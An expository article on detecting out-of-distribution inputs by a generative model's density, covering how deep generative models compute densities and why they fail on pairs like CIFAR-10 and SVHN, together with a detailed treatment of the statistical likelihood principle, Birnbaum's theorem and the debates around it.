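# Likelihood-based out-of-distribution detection and the likelihood principle

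## What does it mean to detect an unusual input by its likelihood?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source from a machine-learning system's training data. One long-standing approach fits a probability model to the training data and treats an input as suspect if the model gives it a low probability density. Machine-learning papers call that density the input's "likelihood". Statisticians use the word for something else, but the two meanings are easy to confuse because they share a formula.

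A classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles has no correct label for a picture of a house number, but it can only output one of those ten, and may well do so with high confidence. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, mention a milder case, in which rotating a handwritten digit led a network to put it confidently in the wrong class. The proposed remedy, which they trace to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, is to train a second model on the photographs without their labels and refuse to classify any input to which this model gives a sufficiently low density. The classifier probably saw few examples close to such an input, so there is little reason to trust its answer.

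### What counts as out of distribution

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another one. Strictly, the distinction depends on where the input came from, so the same image could be either if the two distributions overlap.

Sources can differ through *semantic shift*, which introduces a new category of thing, or *covariate shift*, which keeps the categories but changes the style, lighting or sensor. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a system that encounters a bicycle, a concept absent from its training, and covariate shift with a system that encounters familiar categories at night. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift more exactly as a change in the distribution of inputs while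 the distribution of labels given an input stays the same.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), reports that most detection research aims at semantic shift. A good classifier ought to cope with a dog photographed by a different camera, so rejecting that photograph would be a mistake. The survey makes an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a system should perhaps decline every sample that departs from its training distribution. A density model alone cannot reject changes in subject while accepting changes in appearance, because its formula contains the input but no label. Darkness and the presence of a bicycle can both lower the density, and the density alone is not enough to tell which one did. House numbers differ from photographs of animals in both subject and appearance, so a detector could succeed on them for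 either reason.

### Two readings of one formula

The expression p(x|θ) is the probability, or probability density, of data x under a model with parameters θ. It defines two different functions, as we can show with a coin that is tossed twice. Here x is the number of heads and θ is the chance of heads on each toss.

| θ | x = 0 heads | x = 1 head | x = 2 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
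| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Each row gives the probabilities of the different outcomes for a fixed coin. They add up to 1 because one of the three outcomes must occur. A row therefore shows the *density*, which for discrete data like these is the probability. For the coin with θ = 0.8, "no heads" is unusual because its density is low.

Each column gives the probability of one outcome for each coin. Two heads are sixteen times as probable under θ = 0.8 as under θ = 0.2. The entries in that column add up to 0.93, and they need not add up to 1 because each belongs to a different distribution. Each column is a *likelihood function*, and the likelihood principle, a disputed claim about statistical evidence, concerns only columns.

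In *A data model is not just a “likelihood”*, the statistician Aki Vehtari (2026) complains that people increasingly use "likelihood" for the row as well. He recalls a student who asked how a discrete binomial model could combine with a continuous prior to give a continuous posterior. This works because the calculation uses the column, which is a continuous function of θ even when the row has only a few separate entries.

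Unlike comparisons between coins, the ranking of outcomes depends on how one describes them, which matters for detection. Suppose the record keeps the order of the tosses. "Heads, then tails" has probability 0.16, 0.25 and 0.16 under the three coins, exactly half the entries in the middle column. This constant factor cancels when we compare coins, which is why statisticians define the likelihood function only up to such a factor. But the ranking of outcomes changes. With a fair coin, one head was twice as probable as two heads, whereas "heads, then tails" is exactly as probable as "heads, then heads".

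A density-based detector uses both readings, at different times. During training, the photographs are fixed and an algorithm searches down a column for the θ that makes them most probable. After training, θ is fixed and the inputs vary, so the detector works along a row. Researchers still use the first stage's vocabulary for the second. Nalisnick and colleagues write "log-likelihood" even for images unlike anything in the training set, and a review by Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), *Machine Learning*, uses "density (likelihood)" for the quantity that a detector applies to test data. *Density score* is a less ambiguous name for log p(x|θ) when one trained model uses it to rank inputs from normal to unusual.

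### How a neural network yields a density

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. No table could list the probabilities of all such images, so deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the distribution of their data, use a computation instead. Four families of these models are relevant here.

An **autoregressive model** predicts an image one value at a time. The chain rule of probability turns the predictions into a probability for the whole:

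p(x|θ) = p(x₁|θ) · p(x₂|x₁, θ) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂, θ) · …

PixelCNN, which van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016) presented in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, models an image row by row from the top. For each colour value, it outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible levels, given the values that came before. The model's exact log probability for an image with 3,072 colour values is the sum of the log probabilities it assigned to those values.

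A **normalizing flow** maps an image x to a point z = f(x) of the same dimension by an invertible function, and training shapes f so that the images land where a simple noise distribution, usually a Gaussian, has its mass. The density then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x|θ) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|

Here p(z) is the noise density and J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. The determinant measures how much f stretches a small neighbourhood of x. In one dimension, if f doubles every distance, an interval of data 0.1 wide corresponds to an interval of noise 0.2 wide. Both intervals have the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at z. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in the direction from noise to data, where density rises if the mapping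 contracts a region and falls if it expands one. Experiments on OOD detection often use Glow, a flow that Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018, because its density is exact and splits into the noise-density and determinant terms.

A **variational autoencoder** (VAE) assumes that behind each image lies a latent code z, typically much shorter than the image, with a simple distribution p(z). A decoder network turns a code into a distribution over images, p(x|z). The density of x is the average of p(x|z) over all codes, and with a neural decoder that integral is intractable. An encoder network therefore supplies, for each x, a distribution q(z|x) over plausible codes, and with it a lower bound:

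log p(x|θ) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is taken over codes from the encoder and is high when the decoder can reconstruct x from them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another; here it penalizes codes that are unusual under p(z). The gap between the bound and the model's log density depends on how well the encoder approximates the model's posterior over codes for that x, and Duarte and colleagues caution that it may be large. A detector that scores inputs by the bound can therefore rank two inputs wrongly even if the model's density would rank them correctly.

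A **diffusion model** learns to turn noise into data through many small denoising steps. Each step usually also adds fresh randomness, which makes the exact density of the result at a given point unavailable. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) showed that every such random process has a deterministic counterpart with the same distribution at each moment, called the probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation). To compute an image's density, one runs the image along this ODE back to noise and adds up the expansion and contraction along the way, as if the ODE were a normalizing flow with infinitely many layers. The equivalence assumes that the network has learned the gradient of the log density perfectly. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) points out that when it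 has not, a low value of the usual training loss does not guarantee that the ODE's distribution is close to that of the data.

Pixel values in image files are integers from 0 to 255, but flows and diffusion models define densities over continuous space. Unlike a probability, a density has no upper limit, so a continuous model could raise its score without limit, even on test images, by placing an ever narrower spike on each integer. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain the standard solution, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. They prove that the average log density of the noisy images cannot exceed the average log probability of the original integers under a matching discrete model. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still describes such noise as standard practice.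 Because the log density of the noisy images is a lower bound, a flow looks slightly worse than it should beside a model like PixelCNN that works with the integers directly, as *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) also notes.

### From a density to a decision

The detection rule flags an input x whenever log p(x|θ) is below a threshold τ. A natural way to choose τ is to score normal images that the model did not see in training and set τ so that, say, 5 percent of the scores fall below it. This fixes the false alarm rate without any foreign examples, but it does not determine how many foreign inputs the rule will catch.

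To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of normal inputs that a detector accepts against the share of foreign inputs that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold τ varies. The area under it is the chance that a random foreign input ranks as more unusual than a random normal one. Suppose that three normal images have density scores of −10, −12 and −15, and two foreign images have −13 and −20. The foreign image at −20 scores lower than all three normal ones, and the one at −13 scores lower than two, so five of the six normal–foreign pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. If the foreign images had scored −8 and −9, every pair would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would be 0.

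A high AUROC does not guarantee that a particular threshold works well. In the example, τ = −14 catches only one of the two foreign images and wrongly flags one normal image. Papers therefore often also report performance at a fixed operating point, such as the share of foreign inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95 percent of normal ones.

Tests of this kind usually train on one public image set and draw the foreign inputs from another. A handful of sets recur:

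- CIFAR-10 holds 32 by 32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, in ten classes.
- SVHN holds house numbers cropped from street photographs, in colour and at the same size.
- FashionMNIST holds greyscale pictures of clothing, 28 by 28 pixels.
- MNIST holds handwritten digits in the same format as FashionMNIST.
- CelebA holds photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers scale down to match the set they pair it with.

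Yang and colleagues give the opening example, the pair CIFAR-10 and SVHN, as a typical benchmark, and they add that the two sets must share no labels.

Papers seldom print the total log density of an image, because it grows with the number of pixels. They print *bits per dimension*, the negative log density in base 2 divided by the number of dimensions:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x|θ) / 3,072

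for a 32 by 32 colour image. Lower values mean higher density. The unit comes from data compression: it is roughly the number of bits that a lossless compression scheme built on the model would spend on each colour value. A model that considers all 256 levels equally probable needs 8 bits, and van den Oord and colleagues report 3.14 for PixelCNN on the CIFAR-10 test images.

Dividing an image's total bits by its 3,072 dimensions makes large differences look small. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured an average of 3.464 bits per dimension on its test images, which is 10,641 bits per image, or a natural log density of about −7,376. A change of only 0.1 bits per dimension shifts the total by 307 bits, which multiplies or divides the density by 2³⁰⁷, a number with 93 digits. The same model averaged 2.389 bits per dimension on house numbers, some 3,300 bits per image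 lower than on the CIFAR-10 test images, so the threshold rule fails because it requires house numbers to score higher.

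## What does the likelihood principle say, and why is it disputed?

The likelihood principle, which concerns the columns of the coin table, is the claim that, given a statistical model, all the evidence in the data about θ is in the likelihood function. Because constant factors do not count in that function, the claim has a precise form. Let Ev(E, x) stand for the evidence about θ that comes from observing x in experiment E, and take two experiments, E and E′, that share the parameter θ. Then:

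if p(x|θ) under E equals c · p(y|θ) under E′ for every θ, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on θ, then Ev(E, x) = Ev(E′, y).

In the *weak* form of the principle, E and E′ are the same experiment. Suppose someone tosses a coin 12 times and writes down the order of heads and tails. Every sequence with 3 heads has probability θ³(1 − θ)⁹, so whether the heads came early or late makes no difference to what we infer about θ. Hardly anyone disputes this. The order would matter to someone who doubted that the tosses were independent, but that is a doubt about the model. *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2014) points out that the principle applies only once the model is granted. The controversy is about the *strong* form, in which E and E′ may be different experiments.

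### One record of tosses, two p-values

An experimenter suspects that a coin favours tails. She tosses it 12 times and gets 3 heads, the last on the twelfth toss. She may have planned to make exactly 12 tosses, or to stop at the third head.

| | Plan F: toss 12 times | Plan H: stop at the third head |
|---|---|---|
| What the plan left open | number of heads | number of tosses |
| Likelihood function | 220 θ³(1 − θ)⁹ | 55 θ³(1 − θ)⁹ |
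| Results at least as extreme | 3 heads or fewer | 12 tosses or more |
| p-value against a fair coin | 299/4096 = 7.3% | 67/2048 = 3.3% |

The factors 220 and 55 count the possible sequences. Three heads can fall among 12 tosses in 220 ways, but under plan H the last toss must be a head, which leaves 55 ways to place the other two among the first 11. If she reports the full sequence instead of a count, its probability is θ³(1 − θ)⁹ under either plan, with the same constant factor.

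A p-value is the probability, if the coin is fair, of a result at least as extreme as the actual one. It therefore depends on results that did not occur, which differ between the two plans. The actual result is significant at the conventional 5 percent level under plan H but not under plan F. According to the strong likelihood principle, the evidence about θ is the same under both plans, so a p-value cannot measure it.

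Supporters of the principle find it absurd that an experimenter's unrealised intentions should matter. J. W. Pratt illustrated this with a story that A. W. F. Edwards retells in his book *Likelihood*. An engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes and gets readings between 75 and 99 volts. The statistician analysing them learns that the voltmeter stops at 100 volts, and decides to redo the analysis to allow for readings the meter would have cut off. The engineer reassures him that he had a second meter, good up to 1,000 volts, and would have used it for any tube above 100. When they learn that the second meter was broken that day, the statistician wants a new analysis after all. Yet every reading was accurate, and the likelihood function is the same whether or not the second meter worked.

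Mayo illustrates the case against the principle with a researcher who takes normally distributed measurements with a known spread and tests whether their true mean is zero. He keeps measuring until the average lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 percent level, and reaches it after 169 measurements. Even if the true mean is zero, he was certain to reach the threshold eventually. Yet under the likelihood principle, his data provide the same evidence about the mean as those of a colleague who planned 169 measurements from the start and got the same average. Mayo quotes David Cox, who considered this example sufficient to refute the principle. She also quotes James Berger and Robert Wolpert, who wrote the standard defence of the principle and blame the significance level instead.

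### The law of likelihood is a further claim

The principle settles when two outcomes carry equal evidence. It does not settle which value of θ an outcome favours, or by how much. For that one needs the *law of likelihood*, which Ian Hacking named in 1965: x supports θ = a over θ = b to the degree p(x|a)/p(x|b). In the coin example, the ratio for θ = 0.25 against θ = 0.5 is

(0.25³ × 0.75⁹) / 0.5¹² ≈ 4.8

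under either plan, since the 220 or the 55 cancels. Edwards and, later, Richard Royall made such ratios the basis of a whole theory of evidence.

One can accept the likelihood principle without the law of likelihood. A Bayesian, who describes uncertainty about θ by a probability distribution, might measure evidence by how far the data shift the probability of a hypothesis. That shift depends on the likelihood function and the prior distribution (the one held before seeing the data), so the measure obeys the principle, but it is not a ratio of two likelihoods.

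The law also faces an objection that does not apply to the principle. After any sequence of 12 tosses, someone can propose that exactly this sequence was bound to occur. The data have probability 1 under that hypothesis and 1/4096 under the hypothesis of a fair coin, so by the law they support the first 4,096 times as strongly as the second. Birnbaum raised a counterexample of this type in 1969. *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'* (2015) denies, as its title indicates, that the principle has this consequence. That is plausible for the principle as stated above, which takes a model as given. If the model consists of independent tosses with a chance θ of heads, its hypotheses do not include a predestined mixture of heads and tails.

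### Sufficiency and conditionality

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum published a proof that the strong principle follows from two ideas that many of its opponents already accepted.

One of them is sufficiency. A statistic T(x), meaning any summary of the data, is *sufficient* for θ if, once we know T(x), the rest of the data has a distribution free of θ. An equivalent test is whether the probability of the data splits into two factors:

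p(x|θ) = g(T(x), θ) · h(x)

Here g may depend on θ but depends on the data only through T, while h may depend on the data in any way but not on θ. For an ordered record of 12 tosses, T is the number of heads, g is θ^T(1 − θ)^(12 − T), and h is 1. Given that there were 3 heads, each of the 220 possible orders has probability 1/220 whatever θ is, so the order gives no further information about θ. The *sufficiency principle* is the claim that two outcomes of the same experiment carry the same evidence about θ if a sufficient statistic has the same value for both. Mayo treats it as identical to the weak likelihood principle.

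*Conditionality* concerns experiments that begin with a lottery. In an example that Cox published in 1958, a fair coin decides which of two instruments will measure some quantity. The errors of one have variance 1, those of the other variance 1,000,000. Suppose that the coin picks the poor instrument. A p-value for the procedure as a whole averages over both instruments, and so makes the reading look far more telling than it is. It seems obvious that one should judge the reading by the instrument that produced it. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, write the idea as an equation. If a fair coin chooses between experiments E₁ and E₂, and M is the name for the whole procedure, then

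Ev(M, (j, x)) = Ev(Eⱼ, x)

where j records which experiment the coin chose. The lottery has no connection with θ, so its presence should not alter the evidence.

Conditionality is less obvious to someone who cares about long-run performance. Peña and Berger imagine a factory that tests whether its production line has gone out of adjustment, using an old or a new instrument depending on which is free, with a 5 percent false alarm rate overall. Suppose a fault shifts a part's size by one standard deviation of the old instrument's error and by ten standard deviations of the new one's. A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate on each instrument catches about 26 percent of faults with the old one and practically all with the new one, or 63 percent on average. If the factory instead allows 9.9 percent false alarms on the old instrument and 0.1 percent on the new, the overall rate is still 5 percent,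 but the test catches 69 percent of faults. Judging each reading only by its own instrument would therefore cost the factory money. Conditionality concerns what one reading shows, so a rule for running a production line may reasonably depart from it.

### Birnbaum's proof with the two coin plans

The proof links the outcome "3 heads" of plan F to the outcome "12 tosses" of plan H.

1. **Build a mixture.** Imagine an experiment M that draws lots, with even odds, between plan F and plan H, carries out the plan drawn, and records both the plan and its result. Each probability from the table is halved. The outcome (F, 3 heads) has probability 110 θ³(1 − θ)⁹ and the outcome (H, 12 tosses) has probability 27.5 θ³(1 − θ)⁹.

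2. **Merge the two outcomes.** Define a statistic T that reports every other outcome of M in full but gives these two the same value. Bjørnstad (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, suggests the value 3/12, the proportion of heads in either case. T is sufficient. Given that T is 3/12, the chance that the plan was F is 110/137.5, or 0.8, and this holds for every θ. In terms of the factorisation, g is 110 θ³(1 − θ)⁹ for both outcomes, and h is 1 for the outcome from F and 1/4 for the one from H. *A Unified Scientific Basis for Inference* (2012) puts the constant of proportionality into h in the same way for the general case.

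3. **Apply sufficiency inside the mixture.** T has the same value for both outcomes, so Ev(M, (F, 3 heads)) = Ev(M, (H, 12 tosses)).

4. **Apply conditionality to each outcome.** The lottery is irrelevant, so Ev(M, (F, 3 heads)) = Ev(F, 3 heads), and likewise Ev(M, (H, 12 tosses)) = Ev(H, 12 tosses).

5. **Join the equations.** Ev(F, 3 heads) = Ev(H, 12 tosses).

The coin argument relies only on the two likelihood functions being proportional, so it works for any such pair. Conversely, the strong principle implies both sufficiency and conditionality, because outcomes that share the value of a sufficient statistic have proportional likelihood functions, and so do an outcome of a mixture and the same outcome of the component experiment.

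The result is awkward for frequentist statistics, which judges a method by how often it would err in repeated use. Frequentists generally accept sufficiency and find Cox's example somewhat persuasive, yet they report 7.3 percent for one plan and 3.3 percent for the other.

### Birnbaum's change of mind

Birnbaum soon lost confidence in the principle, as Mayo (2014) recounts in *Rejoinder*, her reply to the comments on her article. By 1968 he found it plausible only if θ has two possible values, and a year later he added that the experimenter must have named them in advance. In 1970 he announced that he had rejected it. In 1975 he blamed his own version of conditionality, an unqualified equivalence, for leading to "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

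His reason was that the principle allows interpretations that are very likely to mislead. The researcher who measures until he reaches 1.96 standard errors is an example. When he stops, the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting mean against a mean of zero is at least exp(1.96²/2), or about 6.8. If the true mean is zero, he is therefore certain to obtain at least 6.8-to-1 support for some false value. But if both values are fixed beforehand, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches k in favour of the false value over the true one is at most 1/k, whatever his stopping rule. This bound makes it reasonable to keep the principle for comparing two named values, as Birnbaum did.

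Birnbaum instead wanted methods to satisfy what he called the confidence concept. A method should rarely find strong evidence for hypothesis A over hypothesis B when B is true, and should find it much more often when A is true. This requirement concerns how a method behaves over many possible outcomes, and the likelihood function of the actual outcome does not contain that information.

### Do the equations really join up?

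None of this shows a fault in the proof. Critics have looked for one in the premises and in the final step.

James Durbin proposed in 1970 to allow conditioning only on features that a minimal (most condensed) sufficient statistic retains. T does not record which plan was drawn, so step 4 fails. Jack Kalbfleisch proposed in 1975 not applying sufficiency to mixtures, which blocks step 3. Both restrictions address an oddity in the proof, which discards the plan's name as uninformative in one step and conditions on it in the next. Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, grants that such restrictions are logically sound but finds them ad hoc. He adds that they may not achieve their purpose, because the irrelevance of the stopping rule seems to follow even from weaker premises. Greg Gandenberger, a philosopher, published a new proof of the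 principle in 2014 that is meant to avoid some of the older objections.

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, questions the step that joins the equations. He treats each principle as a relation that holds between certain pairs of experiment and outcome. Such a relation need not be transitive. For example, 2 and 6 have a common factor greater than 1, and so do 6 and 3, but 2 and 3 do not. If we linked any two numbers connected by a chain of common factors, every number from 2 upwards would be linked to every other, and the relation would no longer distinguish between pairs of them. Evans thinks the theorem needs a further hypothesis, that one must accept every equivalence generated by chaining sufficiency and conditionality, as well as the two principles themselves. He sees no good argument for adding it.

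He illustrates the danger with a model in which θ is 1 or 2 and each observation is a pair of numbers:

| θ | (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

The first number is 1 with probability 1/3 under both values of θ, and the second is 1 with probability 1/2 under both. Both numbers are therefore *ancillary*, meaning that their distributions do not depend on θ, and a broader version of conditionality allows us to condition on any ancillary statistic as if it were a lottery. Suppose we observe (1,1), which is more probable under θ = 1, and our rule is to choose the θ that makes the data more probable. If we condition on the first number, the rule is right with probability 1/2 when θ is 1 and 3/4 when θ is 2. If we condition on the second number, those probabilities are 1/3 and 5/6. Conditionality treats each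 conditional experiment as equivalent to the original, so the two must be equivalent to each other, even though their error rates differ. A supporter of the likelihood principle will see no problem, because the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in both, but a frequentist will want to know which error rates to report.

Evans also proves that chaining applications of this broader conditionality principle yields the full likelihood principle without using sufficiency. He takes this as a sign that the conditionality principle is defective as it stands.

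Peña and Berger answer that Birnbaum had already included the supposedly missing hypothesis by writing Ev as a function, which assigns one value to each pair of experiment and outcome. So if Ev(a) = Ev(b) and Ev(b) = Ev(c), then Ev(a) = Ev(c). They also defend the need for sufficiency, since someone who accepts conditionality only for lotteries like Cox's cannot reach the likelihood principle without it. But they concede that Evans's example is a problem for frequentists, and that they know of no restricted version of conditionality that determines which ancillary statistic to use in every case. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024), a review, however, describes a repaired conditionality principle that does not lead to the likelihood principle.

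The mathematics is no longer in doubt, at least for finite models. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, checked a version of the theorem with Lean, a computer program that verifies proofs. They show that a chain of four applications of the broader conditionality connects any two outcomes with proportional likelihood functions. They also observe that the last step of the proof is automatic once there is a single function Ev for all experiments. It remains open whether a single such function is the right way to represent what conditionality was supposed to express. Birnbaum assumed one, as Peña and Berger point out, but Evans is right that a frequentist need not.

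### Can a frequentist keep both premises?

Mayo objects that the proof uses conditionality and sufficiency in incompatible ways. On her reading, conditionality requires that once you know which experiment produced the data, you use only that experiment's sampling distribution. Step 3 treats the two outcomes as equivalent by considering the mixture as a whole. A frequentist who does that averages the two p-values and reports 5.3 percent for both outcomes. Under step 4, the frequentist must ignore the mixture and report 7.3 or 3.3 percent, depending on which experiment produced the data. The frequentist cannot apply both steps to the same data, so the argument linking 7.3 to 3.3 percent fails. Mayo concludes that one can accept sufficiency and conditionality and still reject the strong likelihood principle.

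Dawid replies that Birnbaum's conditionality principle equates the evidence from the mixture with the evidence from the component, and does not instruct anyone to replace one calculation with another. He agrees that the likelihood principle does not follow from sufficiency and the instruction Mayo describes, but considers this irrelevant to Birnbaum's theorem. In her rejoinder, Mayo insists that she uses Birnbaum's own definition, which includes the phrase "ignoring the over-all structure of the mixture experiment", and that the proof violates this definition by reintroducing the mixture.

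Peña and Berger trace the disagreement to the difference between a method's output, such as a p-value computed for the mixture, and the conclusion a person finally draws. In Mayo's formulation, sufficiency concerns outputs. It requires the method to give both merged outcomes the same number, and 5.3 percent for each satisfies it. Conditionality concerns conclusions, and a person who concludes 7.3 percent after plan F and 3.3 percent after plan H satisfies it. Because the two principles apply to different things, together they don't imply that F and H must lead to the same conclusion. In Birnbaum's formulation, both principles concern conclusions, so a person who draws different conclusions from (F, 3 heads) and (H, 12 tosses) violates sufficiency, because T has the same value for both.

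This diagnosis seems correct to me. Birnbaum's theorem is valid for the principles as he defined them. Mayo has shown that a frequentist can consistently hold weaker principles that still require conditioning on the instrument actually used in Cox's example. But she cannot then claim to accept sufficiency in Birnbaum's sense, because within a mixture she lets her conclusion depend on which plan was used, even though that carries no information about θ.

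### Is it the same θ?

Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, disputes the statement of the strong principle rather than its proof. He argues that a likelihood function is a function on a family of probability distributions, and that θ is only a label for the members of that family. Plan F and Plan H have different families, one of distributions over numbers of heads and the other of distributions over numbers of tosses. Their likelihood functions therefore have different domains and cannot be proportional. Comparing them because both use the letter θ would be like treating fifty Canadian dollars and fifty US dollars as the same amount of money. On this view, the strong principle never applies to two different families, and only the weak principle remains.

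He supports this with the Fisher information, which measures how sharply an experiment is expected to distinguish nearby values of θ. For the coin, it is 12/(θ(1 − θ)) under plan F and 3/(θ²(1 − θ)) under plan H. Both equal 64 at θ = 0.25, but at θ = 0.5 they are 48 and 24. The same step of 0.01 in θ can therefore be a different statistical distance in the two experiments.

The argument is unlikely to persuade supporters of the likelihood principle. In both plans θ is the chance that this coin lands heads, which doesn't depend on what the experimenter intends, whereas a Canadian and a US dollar are worth different amounts. The Fisher information is an average over all the outcomes an experiment could have produced, and the two sides disagree about whether those outcomes matter once we have observed one. Vos accurately describes the dispute as being over whether a shared parameter is enough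 to settle the inference, and suggests "parameter principle" as a better name for that reason.

### Who accepts the principle today, and at what price

*The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'* says that the principle "has few friends". Subjective Bayesians have the most secure position among its supporters. Their prior distribution expresses what they believe about θ before the experiment. They do not need Birnbaum's theorem, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood function and rescales the product to add up to 1, so the 220 and the 55 cancel. With a prior that treats all values of θ as equally probable, the probability that the coin favours tails is 95.4 percent after 3 heads in 12 tosses, under both plan F and plan H. This result depends on the prior, and two people may have different priors.

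Bayesians who want an objective prior often give up the likelihood principle. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice, is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, so it depends on the sampling plan. In the coin example, it gives a posterior mean for θ of 0.269 under plan F and 0.240 under plan H. Mayo quotes a textbook by Jayanta Ghosh and colleagues, who accept that Bayesians have to live with some violations of this kind.

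Followers of Edwards and Royall accept the principle and use likelihood ratios without a prior. They therefore don't have to defend a prior, but a likelihood ratio compares one value of θ with another and does not give the probability that the coin is biased. For a broad hypothesis such as "θ is below 0.5", they also need a way to combine the likelihoods of the many values it covers.

Anyone who accepts the principle has to stop treating p-values, significance levels and confidence intervals as measures of what a particular set of data shows. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) lists p-values, confidence regions and repeated sampling among the ideas the principle rules out, and criticizes statistics courses for now largely ignoring Birnbaum's result. One can still study how often a method errs because, as Bjørnstad stresses, the principle is not about evaluating methods. An experimenter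 can use error rates to choose between plan F and plan H before the first toss, and a regulator can use them to decide which plans to permit.

Most practising statisticians use frequentist methods and so reject the principle, whether or not they have considered it. These methods let them guard against a researcher who keeps collecting data until he likes the result. But they must restrict sufficiency or conditionality, and treat the experimenter's plan as part of the evidence. For example, someone who has only the list of 12 tosses, and doesn't know why the tossing stopped, can compute the likelihood function but not a p-value.

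## When is low density good evidence that an input is out of distribution?

Suppose the fair coin from the first table is the normal source and we observe two tosses. No heads and two heads each have probability 0.25 with this coin, the lowest of any outcome, so a density threshold must treat them alike. Suppose also that the only possible foreign coin has θ = 0.8. Two heads are 2.56 times as probable with the foreign coin as with the fair one, whereas no heads are 6.25 times as probable with the fair coin. Two heads are therefore evidence for the foreign coin and no heads are evidence against it, even though both have the same density under the fair coin. Whether low density is good evidence depends on what foreign sources tend to produce, and the best argument for a density threshold starts with an explicit assumption about those sources.

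### The best test between two known sources

Let p_in be the distribution of normal inputs and p_out the distribution of foreign ones. A detector flags every input in some region. Its false alarm rate is the probability of that region under p_in, and its *power* is the probability of the same region under p_out. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved what is now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If both distributions are fully known, no test has more power at a given false alarm rate than the one that flags x whenever

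p_in(x) / p_out(x) < k

where k is the number that produces the desired false alarm rate. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) presents the lemma as the solution to a constrained optimization: catch as many foreign inputs as possible without exceeding a limit on false alarms.

To prove this, let A be the region that the ratio test flags, and B the region that another test flags at the same false alarm rate. A and B have the same probability under p_in, so the parts left after removing their overlap do too. Call that probability q. Everywhere in the remainder of A, p_out is greater than p_in/k, so foreign inputs fall there with probability at least q/k. Everywhere in the remainder of B, p_out is at most p_in/k, so foreign inputs fall there with probability at most q/k. The other test therefore catches no more foreign inputs than the ratio test. With the two coins and a false alarm rate of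 25 percent, flagging two heads catches the foreign coin 64 percent of the time, and flagging no heads catches it 4 percent of the time.

Since the ratio test is best at every false alarm rate, ranking inputs by the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out. But the ratio requires p_out, which someone who wants to detect unforeseen inputs does not have.

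### Bishop's uniform alternative

Bishop's 1994 paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, dealt with this problem in a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. His solution, as restated in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025), is to assume that novel inputs are spread evenly over a bounded region. If the region has volume V, then p_out(x) is 1/V inside it, and the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x) is V · p_in(x). Because V is constant, it doesn't affect how inputs are ranked, so the best possible test is a threshold on p_in(x), the density of normal data.

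The same assumption gives the probability that a particular input is novel. If a share α of all inputs is novel, Bayes's rule gives

P(novel | x) = (α/V) / (α/V + (1 − α) · p_in(x))

This probability rises as p_in(x) falls, and it reaches one half where p_in(x) = α / ((1 − α)V).

For example, suppose in-distribution data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, novel inputs are uniform between −10 and 10 with density 1/20, and 1 percent of inputs are novel.

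| x | Density of normal data | Probability that x is novel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.0540 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.00443 | 10% |
| 3.65 | 0.00051 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.0000015 | 99.7% |

An input two standard deviations from the mean is almost certainly normal, because novelties are rare and seldom land there. This is true even though only 5 percent of normal inputs lie that far out. A detector that flags every input more than 3.65 standard deviations from the mean raises a false alarm on about one normal input in 3,900 and catches 63 percent of the novelties. The rest fall where normal inputs are so much more common that flagging inputs there would be a mistake.

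The assumed prior and region affect the position of the threshold but not the ranking of inputs within the region. The threshold would move in to 2.92 if 10 percent of inputs were novel, and out to 3.84 if novelties ranged from −20 to 20.

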